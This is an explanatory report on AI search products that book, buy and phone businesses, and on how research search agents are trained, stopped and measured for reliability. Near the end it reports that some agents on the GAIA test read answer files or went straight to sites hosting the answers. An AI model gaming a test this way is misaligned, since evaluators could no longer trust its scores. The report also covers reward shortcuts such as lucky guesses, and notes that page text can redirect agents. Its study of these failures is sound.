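# AI search that acts: reliability and oversight when answers become multi-step actions

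## What do search products now do besides answering?

AI search products respond to requests with text that a language model writes from material on the web. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. The best-known AI search products are Google Search, Google's Gemini assistant app and OpenAI's ChatGPT. At first, these products mostly answered questions with a few paragraphs and links, and left any further steps to the user. They now also run long searches that end in a report, monitor the web while the user is away, fill in forms, telephone businesses and make payments.

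Mistakes can be harder to correct when a search product acts as well as answers. Someone who reads a wrong opening time can still check it before leaving the house, but if the software has already booked, messaged or paid, the user has something to undo. For any of these features, it helps to know how much the software does before a person checks it.

### The basic terms

A user might ask for a table for four at a sushi restaurant in Vancouver on Friday at 6 p.m. Google's *Booking restaurants in Canada just got easier with AI* (2026) includes a similar sample request.

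A language model working alone could write a paragraph about sushi in Vancouver, but it couldn't check which restaurants have a free table. To do that, it needs to make a tool call, which is a request to outside software for an action such as a search, a page load, a click or a payment. Here the model might search for sushi restaurants and then load one restaurant's reservation page.

A reasoning model decides which calls to make. This is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps in text before it answers or acts. Given the request for a table, it might write that "Friday" means the coming Friday, that a counter with three seats is too small for a party of four, and that live availability matters more than reviews.

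An agent is a model that repeatedly chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it stops. If the restaurant is full at six, an agent can try half past six, or another restaurant, without a new instruction from the user. Its trajectory is the full record of its reasoning, its actions and the results it received on one task. For the sushi table, the trajectory would include the searches, the pages they returned, the lack of a table at six and the reasoning that led to half past. If the booking turns out to be for the wrong Friday, a reader can check the trajectory for the step that went wrong.

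Companies use "agent" and "agentic" more loosely than this, so the label is a poor guide to how much a feature will do. Google calls a restaurant search "agentic" even though it ends by giving the user a link, and uses "information agents" for software that watches and reports but books nothing.

### A scale of delegation

The table below orders features by how much the user hands over, with the sushi request as the example throughout.

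| Level of delegation | What happens to the request for a table | Features at this level | Who takes the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single answer with links | The user gets the names of some sushi restaurants, with links | Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode | The user, who does everything after reading |
| A researched report | The user gets a long comparison of restaurants, with citations | Deep Search in AI Mode; deep research in ChatGPT | The user, who decides what to do with the report |
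| Background monitoring | The user gets an alert when something suitable appears | Google's information agents | The user, once the alert arrives |
| Options and a booking link | The user gets restaurants with a free table on Friday, each linked to its booking page | Restaurant, ticket and appointment search in AI Mode | The user, on the booking site |
| Acting after confirmation | The software prepares the booking, pauses, and books when the user approves | Google's "Buy for me" checkout; purchases in Gemini Tasks | The software, after the user's approval |
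| Acting under pre-approval | The software books any table within limits the user set beforehand | Phone bookings in Gemini Tasks, as Google describes them | The software |

Even a single answer can rest on many searches. AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, splits a question into subtopics and searches for all of them at once, a technique that Google's *AI in Search* (May 2025) calls "query fan-out." Google's Deep Search uses the same technique to run hundreds of searches and produce a long, cited report in a few minutes. Modes in which an agent runs many searches and writes such a report are generally called deep research. The report may contain more errors than a short answer and be harder to check, but producing it changes nothing outside the conversation.

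With background monitoring, users let the search product decide when to look. A user starts an information agent by adding "keep me updated" to a search, according to Google's *Catch up on 12 major I/O 2026 moments* (2026). The agent then monitors blogs, news sites, social posts and Google's own live data on finance, shopping and sport, and sends a written update when it finds something relevant. Google's *A new era for AI Search* gives the example of a flat-hunter who lists every requirement once and then hears about listings that meet them. The user still makes the phone call and signs the lease, but may never learn of a suitable flat that the agent passes over, because no alert will reveal the omission.

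For restaurants, AI Mode takes the user as far as the booking page. In Google's *AI Mode in Search gets new agentic features and expands globally*, Stein (2025) explains that the user gives the party size, date, time, place and cuisine. AI Mode then checks several reservation platforms for live availability, and the user picks from a list and follows a link to "take the last step". The Canadian announcement is less careful and promises to take users from "initial craving to confirmed reservation". Users still have to confirm the booking themselves, as BGR's *Google Search AI Mode Can Help You Make Dinner Reservations* pointed out when the feature first appeared.

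Google's shopping checkout can buy products as well as find them. The shopper sets a target price for a product, and Google tracks the price automatically. When it falls far enough, the shopper gets a notification with a "Buy for me" button, then a page to confirm the payment method, address and shipping (9to5Google, 2025). Google's software then buys the item on the merchant's website. The order waits for the shopper's approval, although the headline of PYMNTS's *Google Upgrades Shopping AI to Call Stores and Place Orders Automatically* suggests that it goes through unattended. MediaPost's *Google's New Agents Browse, Call Stores, Buy Things* also describes the shopper confirming the purchase after the price drop. This kind of pause, in which the agent asks the user to approve a specific action, is called a confirmation.

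Pre-approval means permission given in advance for a class of actions, often with a spending cap. Consumer products have only begun to reach this level. In the clearest case so far, Josh Woodward, the Google vice-president responsible for the Gemini app, asked Gemini to phone the two nearest car dealerships and book an early Friday service for the family minivan. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) reports that Gemini called both at once, waited on hold, booked a time and entered it in Woodward's calendar, all in under five minutes. Nothing in the article suggests that he gave a second approval before the booking, so his original request seems to have served as permission for any slot that fitted it.

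Purchases in the same product work differently. The user can set a hard spending cap, but purchases within it still need the user's approval, because Google designed Gemini to pause before critical steps such as clicking "Buy".

### Google's path from links to errands

Google got to this point in about twenty months, starting on 5 March 2025, when AI Mode appeared as an experiment for paying subscribers (PPC Land, 2026). On 20 May 2025 Google opened it to all adults in the United States and announced that it would add Project Mariner, its software for operating live web pages. Google demonstrated this with a request for two affordable tickets to a Saturday baseball game. AI Mode would compare hundreds of tickets and fill in the forms, and the user would complete the purchase on whichever site they preferred.

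The first version to reach users, on 21 August 2025, was narrower. It covered only restaurants and was limited to American subscribers to AI Ultra, one of Google's paid plans, who had switched on an experimental setting. It drew on partners such as OpenTable and Resy as well as on Mariner's browsing. Search Engine Journal's *Google Extends AI Travel Planning And Agentic Booking In Search* reported that in November 2025 Google opened restaurant booking to everyone in the United States and extended booking to event tickets and local appointments for users of its experimental Labs programme. Canada and the United Kingdom followed on 10 April 2026, and Clemence (2026) announced the UK launch that day in *Booking restaurants in the UK just got easier with AI in Search*. PPC Land counted eight local booking platforms behind the British version. In each version, Google gathered the options and a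 partner's website took the booking.

Google introduced phone calls and payments separately. According to PPC Land's timeline, it began placing automated calls to American businesses in July 2025 to ask about prices and availability. By that November, according to Google's *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping*, a shopper who searched for certain products "near me" could tap "Let Google Call", answer a few questions about the item and have software call stores. These calls collected information and did not commit the user to anything. Google also began rolling out its "Buy for me" checkout in November, six months after first mentioning it.

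At its developer conference on 19 May 2026, Google announced the information agents and extended the booking feature to local experiences and services. In its example, a user wants a private karaoke room for six on a Friday night at a place that serves food late. Search would return current prices and availability with "direct links to finish booking", so here too the user completed the booking. For home repair, beauty and pet care, users could also ask Google to call businesses for them. Google had promised the information agents to subscribers on two paid plans, Pro and Ultra, during the summer. *Google Rolls Out AI Mode Information Agents To Ultra Subscribers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Ultra subscribers got them first, by 12 June, in every language and market where AI Mode operates.

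In July 2026, Google's AI Mode gained connections to other apps. Tate (2026), in *Google AI Mode now integrates with Canva, YouTube Music and Instacart*, listed making playlists, designing flyers and compiling shopping lists among the new uses. These are actions in the sense that they create something in another service, though a playlist is easy to delete.

Google took the larger step outside Search, in the Gemini app, when it introduced Gemini Spark at the May conference. Spark is an agent that runs on Google's servers, so it keeps working when the user closes the laptop. Users could give it recurring tasks and connect it to Gmail, Docs and other Google services, and Google designed it to ask before "high-stakes actions like spending money or sending emails". Google released it first to selected testers and then to American Ultra subscribers, according to Technopolis News' *Google widens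 Gemini Tasks access on its new Hydrogen model* (2026). Google renamed it Tasks in October.

On 17 November 2026, Google made Tasks free in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India (Woodward, 2026, *Put Gemini to work for you*). Users can switch Gemini from "Chat" to "Task" on the app's home screen. In the new version, Gemini can phone businesses to make appointments, sign in to websites with stored passwords and pay by card. Users can also send it errands by text message or forwarded email. Steele (2026) reported in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* that Gemini needs a person's approval before it gives out payment details or private account information.

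Woodward's other examples were a $389 electricity bill, which Gemini traced to a heat pump switching on at peak prices, and a phone charger, for which it found a $10 discount code. These examples show what Google has in mind, but they are weak evidence of how often such tasks succeed, because Woodward, who heads the product, chose them. Woodward also conceded in the same post that testing had not eliminated every mistake. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, noted that Google also acknowledges that the agent sometimes hands the final click back to the user. A delegated task can therefore end as the restaurant search does, with the user completing it on an open page.

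### OpenAI and other companies

OpenAI built its research and action features as separate products and then merged them. Deep research ran multi-step searches and wrote reports. Operator carried out tasks in a web browser on a remote machine. On 17 July 2025 the company released ChatGPT agent. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* describes it as a combination of the two, with a terminal for running code and connections to outside data sources such as Google Drive. For the sushi request, a single system could now compare the restaurants, go to the booking page and fill in the form.

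OpenAI also launched its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, but withdrew it after ten months, as Hale (2026) reported on 13 July 2026 in *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*. Since 15 October 2026, ChatGPT has instead been able to work in a browser people already use, through an extension for Google Chrome that has two modes. In Chat mode, it reads the user's open tabs to gather information. In Work mode, it controls the tabs and can send messages, fill in forms and download files.

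The two modes delegate very different amounts to the assistant, and within Work mode the user's wording can change where it stops. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*, reproduced several of OpenAI's sample prompts. One asks ChatGPT to complete an event registration form "and stop before submitting", which leaves submission to the user. Another asks it to fill out a new dentist's form and add the appointment to two calendars, and sets no such limit. Rijo also observed that in Work mode the assistant clicks and types in pages where the user is typically already signed in. A remote browser like Operator's does not start with those open sessions, so the same instruction can let the assistant do more in the Chrome version.

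By late 2025, Perplexity, whose main product is an AI answer engine, had a feature called "Buy With Pro" that let American subscribers research and buy items without leaving its interface. PYMNTS noted that the feature did not call stores or buy items automatically under preset rules.

Amazon has blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, from shopping on its site. Steele mentions this dispute alongside United Airlines' announcement of a policy restricting AI agents on its own platform. Businesses can also opt out of calls from Gemini, which discloses at the start of each call that it is an AI. Whether a feature takes the last step therefore depends partly on whether the other company, such as the sushi restaurant or the platform that handles its reservations, is willing to deal with software.

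### Who can use these features, and who does

Published user totals cover whole products, so they can include people who ask questions but never delegate a task. Google said AI Mode had more than one billion monthly users in May 2026, a year after its American launch, and that queries had more than doubled every quarter. Rijo put the Gemini app's monthly users above one billion in November.

Google's figures for its agent features describe how many people have access to them. Its November announcement said it was offering Tasks free of charge to "hundreds of millions of people." Such totals put only a loose upper limit on how many people have switched the app from Chat to Task, how many errands they have set and how many of those errands ended in a purchase. Information agents were first available only to subscribers to a single paid plan, a much smaller group.

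Access also varies by place and function. On 3 December 2026, Google extended Tasks from six countries to 184 more markets, according to *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait* (Simons, 2026). Simons attributed Europe's absence to privacy rules there, apparently as an inference; Woodward said only that Google hoped to enable Tasks for Europe next. At the November launch, phone calls to businesses worked only in the United States, and not in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana or Nebraska. Someone in Vancouver could therefore have used Tasks to look for the sushi table, but not to call the restaurant.

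OpenAI announced that the Chrome extension was available on all ChatGPT plans, but Rijo could not establish whether tab control was also available on all of them.

### Google's plan for Search

Tasks belongs to the Gemini app, while most of what Google Search offers still ends in an answer, an alert or a link. Google intends to change that. *Google wants to transform Search into a proactive ‘personal knowledge agent’* (McNeal, 2026) summarises an internal document that *Business Insider* obtained in November 2026, which sets out the company's aims for Search in 2027 and beyond. Liz Reid, who runs Search, says in the document that Google wants the product to become a "personal knowledge agent". It would know a user's interests, subscriptions and favourite creators, and would draw on the user's apps and data. It would also save users time "by taking action for you".

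Google also plans for Search to monitor a user's projects closely enough to keep the user up to date without any effort on their part. Discover, the company's feed of suggested articles, would offer AI-generated material on subjects that matter to the user "even if no one has written about the topic before". This goes further than the information agents, which report on what other people have published.

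Google's internal roadmap contains no launch date, rollout schedule or indication of who would get the new version, according to EconoTimes' *Internal Google Roadmap Envisions Search That Learns, Advises and Acts* (2026). Some coverage still made it sound like a scheduled release, including Schwartz's *Google Search to become personal knowledge agent in 2027* (2026). The roadmap is good evidence of what Google's leadership wants but weak evidence of what Search will do in any given month of 2027. In an email, Reid also acknowledged "shifting user sentiment" and fatigue with low-quality content.

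## How does one request become a series of steps?

An agent can't plan every step of a request in advance, because what it should do next often depends on what it has just found. It therefore works in a loop, adding each result to a record that guides its next choice.

### The loop

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, introduced this way of combining reasoning and action in language models. Most deep research agents still follow it, according to Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenResearcher*. One step, numbered t, goes as follows:

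1. The model starts from the history, hₜ. This contains the user's request, the model's instructions, a list of its tools and the record of all earlier steps.
2. It writes a thought, rₜ, such as "six is full, so try half past".
3. It picks an action, aₜ, from its policy, π(a | hₜ). The policy gives each possible action a probability, given the history.
4. Outside software carries out the action and returns an observation, oₜ, such as a list of free tables.
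5. The scaffold, which is the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and limits, adds all three to the history: hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + (rₜ, aₜ, oₜ).

The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of making another tool call. *LiteResearcher* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also includes the new thought in the policy, as π(a | hₜ, rₜ), because the model writes the thought first and the action depends on it.

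A thought changes only the history, but it can still have large effects because every later action depends on the history. If the agent writes down the wrong date for Friday, it will probably search for tables on that date.

Yao and colleagues tested the loop by giving PaLM-540B, a Google language model, three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, and finish with an answer. They showed the model a few handwritten trajectories rather than training it for the task. On a fact-checking test, it scored 60.9% with the loop, against 56.3% when it reasoned without looking anything up. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, it did slightly worse with the loop (27.4% against 29.4%).

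The researchers then read a sample of the HotpotQA trajectories. Invented facts or reasoning explained 56% of the failures without search and none with it. However, the model with search sometimes got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions, and in 23% of its failures the search had returned nothing useful.

### One search, many searches and repeated searches

A simpler design searches only once. The software sends the question to a search engine, adds the results to the question and has the model write an answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. The model cannot request more results.

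AI Mode uses query fan-out, which sends out many searches at once. In an example from Google's guide for website owners, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model might also search for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Nick Fox, a senior vice-president at Google, put the number of searches for a single request at tens, hundreds or even thousands. Searches that run at the same time cannot build on each other's results, and the user still gets one reply. A fan-out can also be one step in a longer task, as in Google's baseball-ticket demonstration.

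Repeated searching helps most when one fact leads to the next. Sun, Wu and Mao (2026), in *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable*, compared several designs on seven sets of factual questions, using the same small model throughout. The model averaged 31.5% from memory and 48.0% with one search. Search-o1, which uses prompting alone to make the model search repeatedly, averaged 48.1%. It scored much higher than one search on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where questions link several facts (45.6% against 21.6%), but lower on all three sets of single-fact questions. Search-R1, which trains the model to search repeatedly, averaged 60.4%.

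### How models learn to search

Google and OpenAI publish little about how they train the models in their consumer products, so the details have to come from research systems.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an early example, used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The model could search repeatedly, up to a fixed number of actions. The reward depended only on the final answer, and was 1 if that answer exactly matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

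One common method for using such rewards is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same question several times, and the training software scores attempt i by comparing its reward, Rᵢ, with the rewards of the whole group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four of eight attempts are right, each right attempt scores about +1 and each wrong one about −1. The score applies to everything the model wrote in that attempt, so training reinforces a pointless search in a successful attempt and discourages a good search in a failed one. If all eight attempts are right, or all are wrong, the comparison provides no training signal, so Qu and colleagues kept only questions that their current model answered correctly between one and seven times out of eight.

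Tasks have since become much longer. Search-R1's trajectories had two to five turns, according to Li and colleagues, while *SearchArt* (Huawei Cloud Post-Training Team, 2026) allowed up to 100. The team first trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, to imitate successful trajectories from larger models, then used reinforcement learning with a correct final answer as the main goal. Fixed rules checked the answer where possible, and a language model judged the rest.

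SearchArt adds two smaller rewards for how the agent works. One requires every tool call to have a valid format. The other depends on the number of turns. With a limit of 100 turns, it is negative below 10, highest from 20 to 70 and negative again above 80. The team had found that many overlong attempts consisted of repetitive searches that turned up little. After training, the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, rose from 61.0% to 70.1%.

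*LexiHorizon* (2026) uses a capped bonus to encourage more searching. The agent earns it only if the final answer gets at least partial credit, so extra calls alone aren't enough.

Neither system's reward depends on whether the pages the agent read support its answer. According to *KnowGPO* (2026), most search agents still learn from a single right-or-wrong reward at the end, which leaves the value of each search unknown. An agent can earn that reward with a lucky guess or by checking only part of the question. In the sushi example, it might name a restaurant without checking for a table on Friday, and happen to be right.

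Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, found signs of this problem. They compared an agent before and after final-answer training, on questions it answered correctly both times. Each question contained about ten facts to check. The pages the agent cited supported 6.2 of these facts before training and 5.3 after.

The training also raised the agent's BrowseComp score from 12.2% to 16.0% within the text limit used in training. At twice that limit, the training lowered the score from 20.5% to 18.9%. The researchers then added a reward for supported facts, which the agent received only when its answer was also correct. This version supported 6.6 facts and scored 24.8% at the longer limit.

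A right-or-wrong reward also gives an agent no incentive to decline a question, because "not enough information" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained an agent this way, and it declined 1.2% of questions and answered about 44% wrongly. A fixed reward for declining can make a model decline too often. When the researchers set this reward at just 0.05 for a model that had not first learned from example searches, it declined 99.9% of questions.

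Adjusting the reward based on how often the model had previously answered each question correctly improved the results. The agent then declined to answer 19% of questions. Of the answers it gave, 66% were right, up from 56%, while the share of all questions it answered correctly fell only from 55% to 53%.

### Deciding when to stop

Stopping is an action the policy can choose, like any other. *DRNOISE* (2026) models a research agent as choosing between another query and "stop" after each search, within a fixed budget. The decision to stop comes from the same learned probabilities as every other action unless the designers add a separate test of whether the agent has enough evidence.

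Agents often continue when they have reason to stop. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents could keep searching even after judging their results useless. When the researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, that it could answer without evidence, it stopped earlier, but when it stopped did not depend on what it had found. Agents told of a limit on steps stopped when they reached it. When the prompt described a slower backup search tool, Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen3-32B switched to it after the first useless result. This shows that they could act on a judgement that a search had failed, though they rarely did so by stopping.

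Agents also commonly stop too early. *DoGBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, SeekBench, in which search agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of trajectories. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents in online environments designed to steer their choices. On its hard set, all 50 failed attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol ended on page 1 of 88. The agent bought a product that met the requirements, but the best one was further down the list. Some shoppers would accept that, but stopping there gives whoever orders the list considerable influence over what the agent buys.

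Training can address both errors. Sun and colleagues reward each search by how much its results improve the estimated reliability of the model's next conclusion. Their agent made 20.9% fewer searches than an earlier method on single-fact questions and 6.6% more on questions that combine facts.

Designers can also take part of the decision away from the model. SearchArt includes a tool called Check, which scores the evidence for an answer from 0 to 100. The agent may give a definite answer only if the score is above 90. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) describes a separate controller that tracks how many new documents the searches return. If that number stays near zero for many steps, the controller first intervenes and gives the agent time to recover. It stops the agent only after several interventions have failed. The number of new documents is an imperfect measure of progress,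 since a search can keep finding new pages that do not answer the question.

### When the history gets too long

The history has to fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). In its reinforcement learning, SearchArt used a window of 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Long web pages can fill that space quickly, and some of the trajectories Li and colleagues collected contain more than 100 tool calls.

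For questions with a short answer, SearchArt deletes all earlier tool calls once the history reaches a set fraction of its limit, and the agent starts searching again. LiteResearcher uses another model to compress each earlier step into one sentence. For long reports, SearchArt stores full web pages separately and gives the model short summaries during planning. It then writes each chapter using only the evidence for that chapter.

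All of these methods can remove information the agent later needs. After a full reset, it may reconsider restaurants it has already ruled out. A one-sentence summary might keep "has tables on Friday" and drop "counter seating only".

Because these research systems only read, a lost detail slows them down or makes the answer worse. The consequences are more serious for an agent that makes bookings. If its history no longer shows that it submitted a form, it might submit the form again. A separate log of completed actions would help prevent this. *Beyond Fluency* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by Google staff, recommends keeping a record of every tool call outside the model.

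### How an action reaches a website or business

A model produces text, so other software has to turn "book the table" into a booking. Some ways of doing this leave better evidence of what happened than others.

**Operating a web page.** An agent can use a website much as a person does. Google explains that browser agents may analyse screenshots or inspect the DOM, the browser's internal outline of a page. They may also use the accessibility tree, a simplified outline that supports screen readers for blind people. The agent can choose where to click from a screenshot, or use the page structure to choose a labelled element such as a "Reserve" button.

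An agent can click through many sites that have made no arrangements for agents, and the user can watch or review the screenshots later. It is harder to tell exactly what a click did. The button may not mention a fee, the page may change before the click, and text on the page may redirect the agent. Often the only evidence of success is a page with the word "confirmed" on it.

**Calling a partner's interface.** An application programming interface (API) lets two companies' software exchange requests in a fixed format. A booking request might contain a restaurant, a date, a time and a party size. Stein says restaurant search in AI Mode uses direct integrations with partners, among other methods.

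Fixed fields make automatic checks easier. Software can reject a request without a date before it reaches the restaurant, and the reply can include a reference number that both companies can look up. Sinha and colleagues warn that agents still invent tools or supply wrong values, and recommend checking the format or simulating the call first. But a format check won't catch a correctly formatted request for the wrong Friday. The user can't watch the exchange, so they depend on the company to show what it sent.

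**Using a shared protocol.** A protocol gives many businesses the same interface. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) defines common messages for shopping tasks such as checkout. WebMCP, a proposed browser standard, lets a website offer named functions, such as "reserve table", to an agent so that the agent doesn't have to find the right button. Google describes protocols like UCP as "emerging" in its guide and expects them to let Search agents do more.

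With a shared format, one automatic check can work across many businesses, but the agent still relies on each business to describe its functions accurately. A function called "check availability" might also place a hold on a table, and a format check would not detect that.

A phone call can reach a restaurant that takes no online bookings, but the result is the hardest to verify. The person who answers may mishear the time, and the only record may be a name in a paper diary. A recording shows what each side said, but not what the restaurant wrote down. A confirmation text from the restaurant would be better evidence.

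The choice of route can also affect what customers see. PPC Land recounts reports from March 2025 that Google had replaced some American restaurants' online booking links with a calling feature, without telling the owners. Some of those restaurants then appeared to have no tables available.

### The sushi request in ten steps

The table shows an invented trajectory for an agent that uses a booking website and asks before completing the booking. The user wants a restaurant table for four in Vancouver at 6 p.m. on Friday, 11 December 2026.

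| Step | Thought | Action | Observation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find some candidates | Search for sushi restaurants in Vancouver | A list of restaurants with links | Reads only |
| 2 | Check that the first can seat four | Open its website | A counter with three seats | Reads only |
| 3 | Too small, so try the second | Open its booking page | A form for date, time and party size | Reads only |
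| 4 | "Friday" means 11 December | Check for a table for four at 6 p.m. | Full at 6, free at 6:30 | Reads only |
| 5 | The user asked for 6 | Ask the user about 6:30 | The user agrees | Changes nothing at the restaurant |
| 6 | Secure the table | Select 6:30 | The site holds it for five minutes | **Changes something:** other diners can't book the table during the hold |
| 7 | The form needs contact details | Enter the user's name and phone number | A $25 no-show fee per person appears | Prepares a change; some sites save details before submission |
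| 8 | The user hasn't seen this fee | Show the user the full booking and the fee | The user approves | Changes nothing at the restaurant |
| 9 | The user has approved | Click "Complete booking" | A confirmation number | **Changes something:** the table is booked and the fee terms apply |
| 10 | Check what the site recorded | Look up the booking by its number | Four people, 11 December, 6:30 p.m. | Reads only |

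The hold expires by itself, but the completed booking stays until someone cancels it. The final lookup checks the site's own record of the booking, which is useful because the agent's summary could repeat an earlier mistake about the date.

In AI Mode, the user would take over before the hold. An agent that could book through a partner's interface might complete most of the task in two API calls, one to list the free tables and one to create the booking, and the software could ask for the user's approval between them. A phone call is more awkward, because the restaurant may offer 6:30 and expect an immediate answer. The agent would have to keep the restaurant waiting while it contacted the user, unless the user had already said which times were acceptable.

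## Why can a capable agent still be unreliable?

An agent can be good at every step of a task and still often fail to finish it. The sushi booking took ten steps, and a mistake in any one of several would have left the user with the wrong table or none. Longer tasks have more steps where this can happen, so it matters more whether the agent catches its own mistakes.

### How mistakes add up

Suppose an agent must get all n steps of a task right, and each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of completing the task is then pⁿ. At 95% per step, the agent completes a ten-step task about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). At 99% per step, it completes a 50-step task about as often (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61).

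| Success per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

The formula is a fair warning about long tasks, but it predicts real agents' results badly. SearchArt's agent scored 70.1% on BrowseComp. If it took 50 turns per question, the formula would imply that 99.3% of turns succeeded, but search agents often run searches that find nothing useful.

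Many steps can fail without spoiling the result. If the website of the three-seat sushi restaurant had failed to load, the user would still have got the same table. If only five of the ten steps can spoil the booking, an agent with 95% success per step makes the right booking 77% of the time instead of 60%.

The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent, but in practice they tend to occur together. If an agent gets the date of "Friday" wrong, for instance, its search, selection and submission will all be wrong. In the extreme case, an agent gets every step right on 95% of its ten-step tasks and every step wrong on the other 5%. Its success rate per step is still 95%, but it also completes 95% of the tasks.

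Agents can also repair mistakes. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and fixes a share r of its errors, a step ends in an unrepaired error with probability (1 − p)(1 − r). With p = 0.95 and r = 0.8, that probability is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. The success rate per step rises from 95% to 99%, and the success rate over ten steps rises from about 60% to about 90%. Without repairs, the agent would have to make 80% fewer mistakes to get the same improvement.

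How often an agent fixes its mistakes depends heavily on the kind of mistake. When a website times out, the agent receives an error message and can try again. When the agent enters the wrong date, the site accepts it and returns a confirmation number, just as it would for the right one. Some mistakes can't be fully repaired, such as a message sent to the wrong person, which the agent can apologise for but not unsend.

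### One good run or five

These probabilities are hard to observe directly, so researchers usually run whole tasks and report a success rate, the share of attempts that end correctly. Two agents with the same success rate can be very different to use. For example, Agent A might have an 80% chance of succeeding on any task, while Agent B always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest.

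Two measures separate them. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If p now stands for the chance of completing a whole task, and the attempts are independent:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Researchers work these out for each task and then average over all tasks.

| | Success rate | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
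| Agent A: 80% on every task | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| Agent B: always succeeds on 80% of tasks | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Someone who asked Agent A to book the same restaurant every week would get five correct bookings in a row only about a third of the time. Agent B's first booking would show whether it could do the job, and the user could stop asking if it couldn't.

Agent A does better on pass@5, which is the right measure when a program can check each attempt and failures do no harm, because the agent can try again until it succeeds. Errands seldom meet those conditions. A wrong booking may carry a fee, and the user may not discover the mistake until Friday evening. For an agent that acts without a check on each result, pass^k is closer to what the user experiences.

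### How Princeton tested 15 agents

Researchers at Princeton University ran 15 agents repeatedly on the same tasks, taken from two existing tests, and varied the conditions. Their *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* presents the results. Each agent uses a model that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, and GPT-5.2 appears twice at different reasoning settings.

GAIA contains questions that are easy to understand but take work to answer. The agent may have to browse the web, read a spreadsheet or run code. The team used 165 questions at three levels of difficulty, from one or two steps up to six or more. Each has one short correct answer, which the agent must match, and people typically get more than 90% right. GAIA is fairly close to consumer search, but the agent only finds answers and doesn't book or buy anything.

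τ-bench, named after the Greek letter tau, does test actions. Its evidence comes from business software, since the agent works for a company's customer service department and not for the customer. A second language model plays a customer who wants, say, an earlier flight. The agent has to follow the airline's policy while it looks up and changes bookings. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, this test introduced pass^k and grades the agent by comparing the final state of the database with the intended one. An agent that tells the customer it has moved the flight, but hasn't, therefore fails.

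Both tests had faults. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench, the team kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because some answer keys contained the wrong passenger details, some required cancellations that the airline's policy forbids, and some tasks asked for flights on dates that had already passed. Removing these tasks improved the agents' measured calibration in particular, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

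On GAIA, some agents could get to the answers. The correct answer was in a file the agent could access, file paths included the name of the test, and in many cases agents went straight to a website that hosted the answers. Princeton researchers fixed all three problems for the final version of the study.

The researchers ran each task five times under normal conditions. They then tested the agents with five rewordings of each request, with tool faults, and with changes to the data format. They grouped twelve measures under four headings. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

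| Dimension | Measure | The question for a restaurant booking |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Does the same request succeed every time, or fail every time? |
| | Mix of actions | Does the agent search, read and click in similar proportions each time? |
| | Order of actions | Does it do these things in the same order? |
| | Resources | Does it need a similar amount of computing and a similar number of calls? |
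| Robustness | Faults | Does it still succeed when a tool call fails? |
| | Environment | Does it still succeed when a site writes 18:00 as 6 p.m.? |
| | Prompts | Does it still succeed when the user words the request differently? |
| Predictability | Calibration | Are about 80% of bookings right when it is 80% confident? |
| | Discrimination | Is it more confident about right bookings than wrong ones? |
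| | Brier score | How far is its confidence in each booking from the actual result? |
| Safety | Compliance | Does it follow the rules, such as asking before it accepts a fee? |
| | Harm severity | When it breaks a rule, how bad are the consequences? |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately because a few serious failures could go unnoticed in an average.

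The team used a single scaffold for each test, so each result reflects both the model and the scaffold. Gemini Tasks and ChatGPT agent have their own scaffolds and could do better or worse with the same models. The airline results also rest on only 26 tasks, so one task changes the score by almost four percentage points.

### The same request, a different result

For outcome consistency, the team wanted a score of 1 for a task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for an even split. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs, the variance of the results is p(1 − p). This is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 1/4. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives:

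consistency = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

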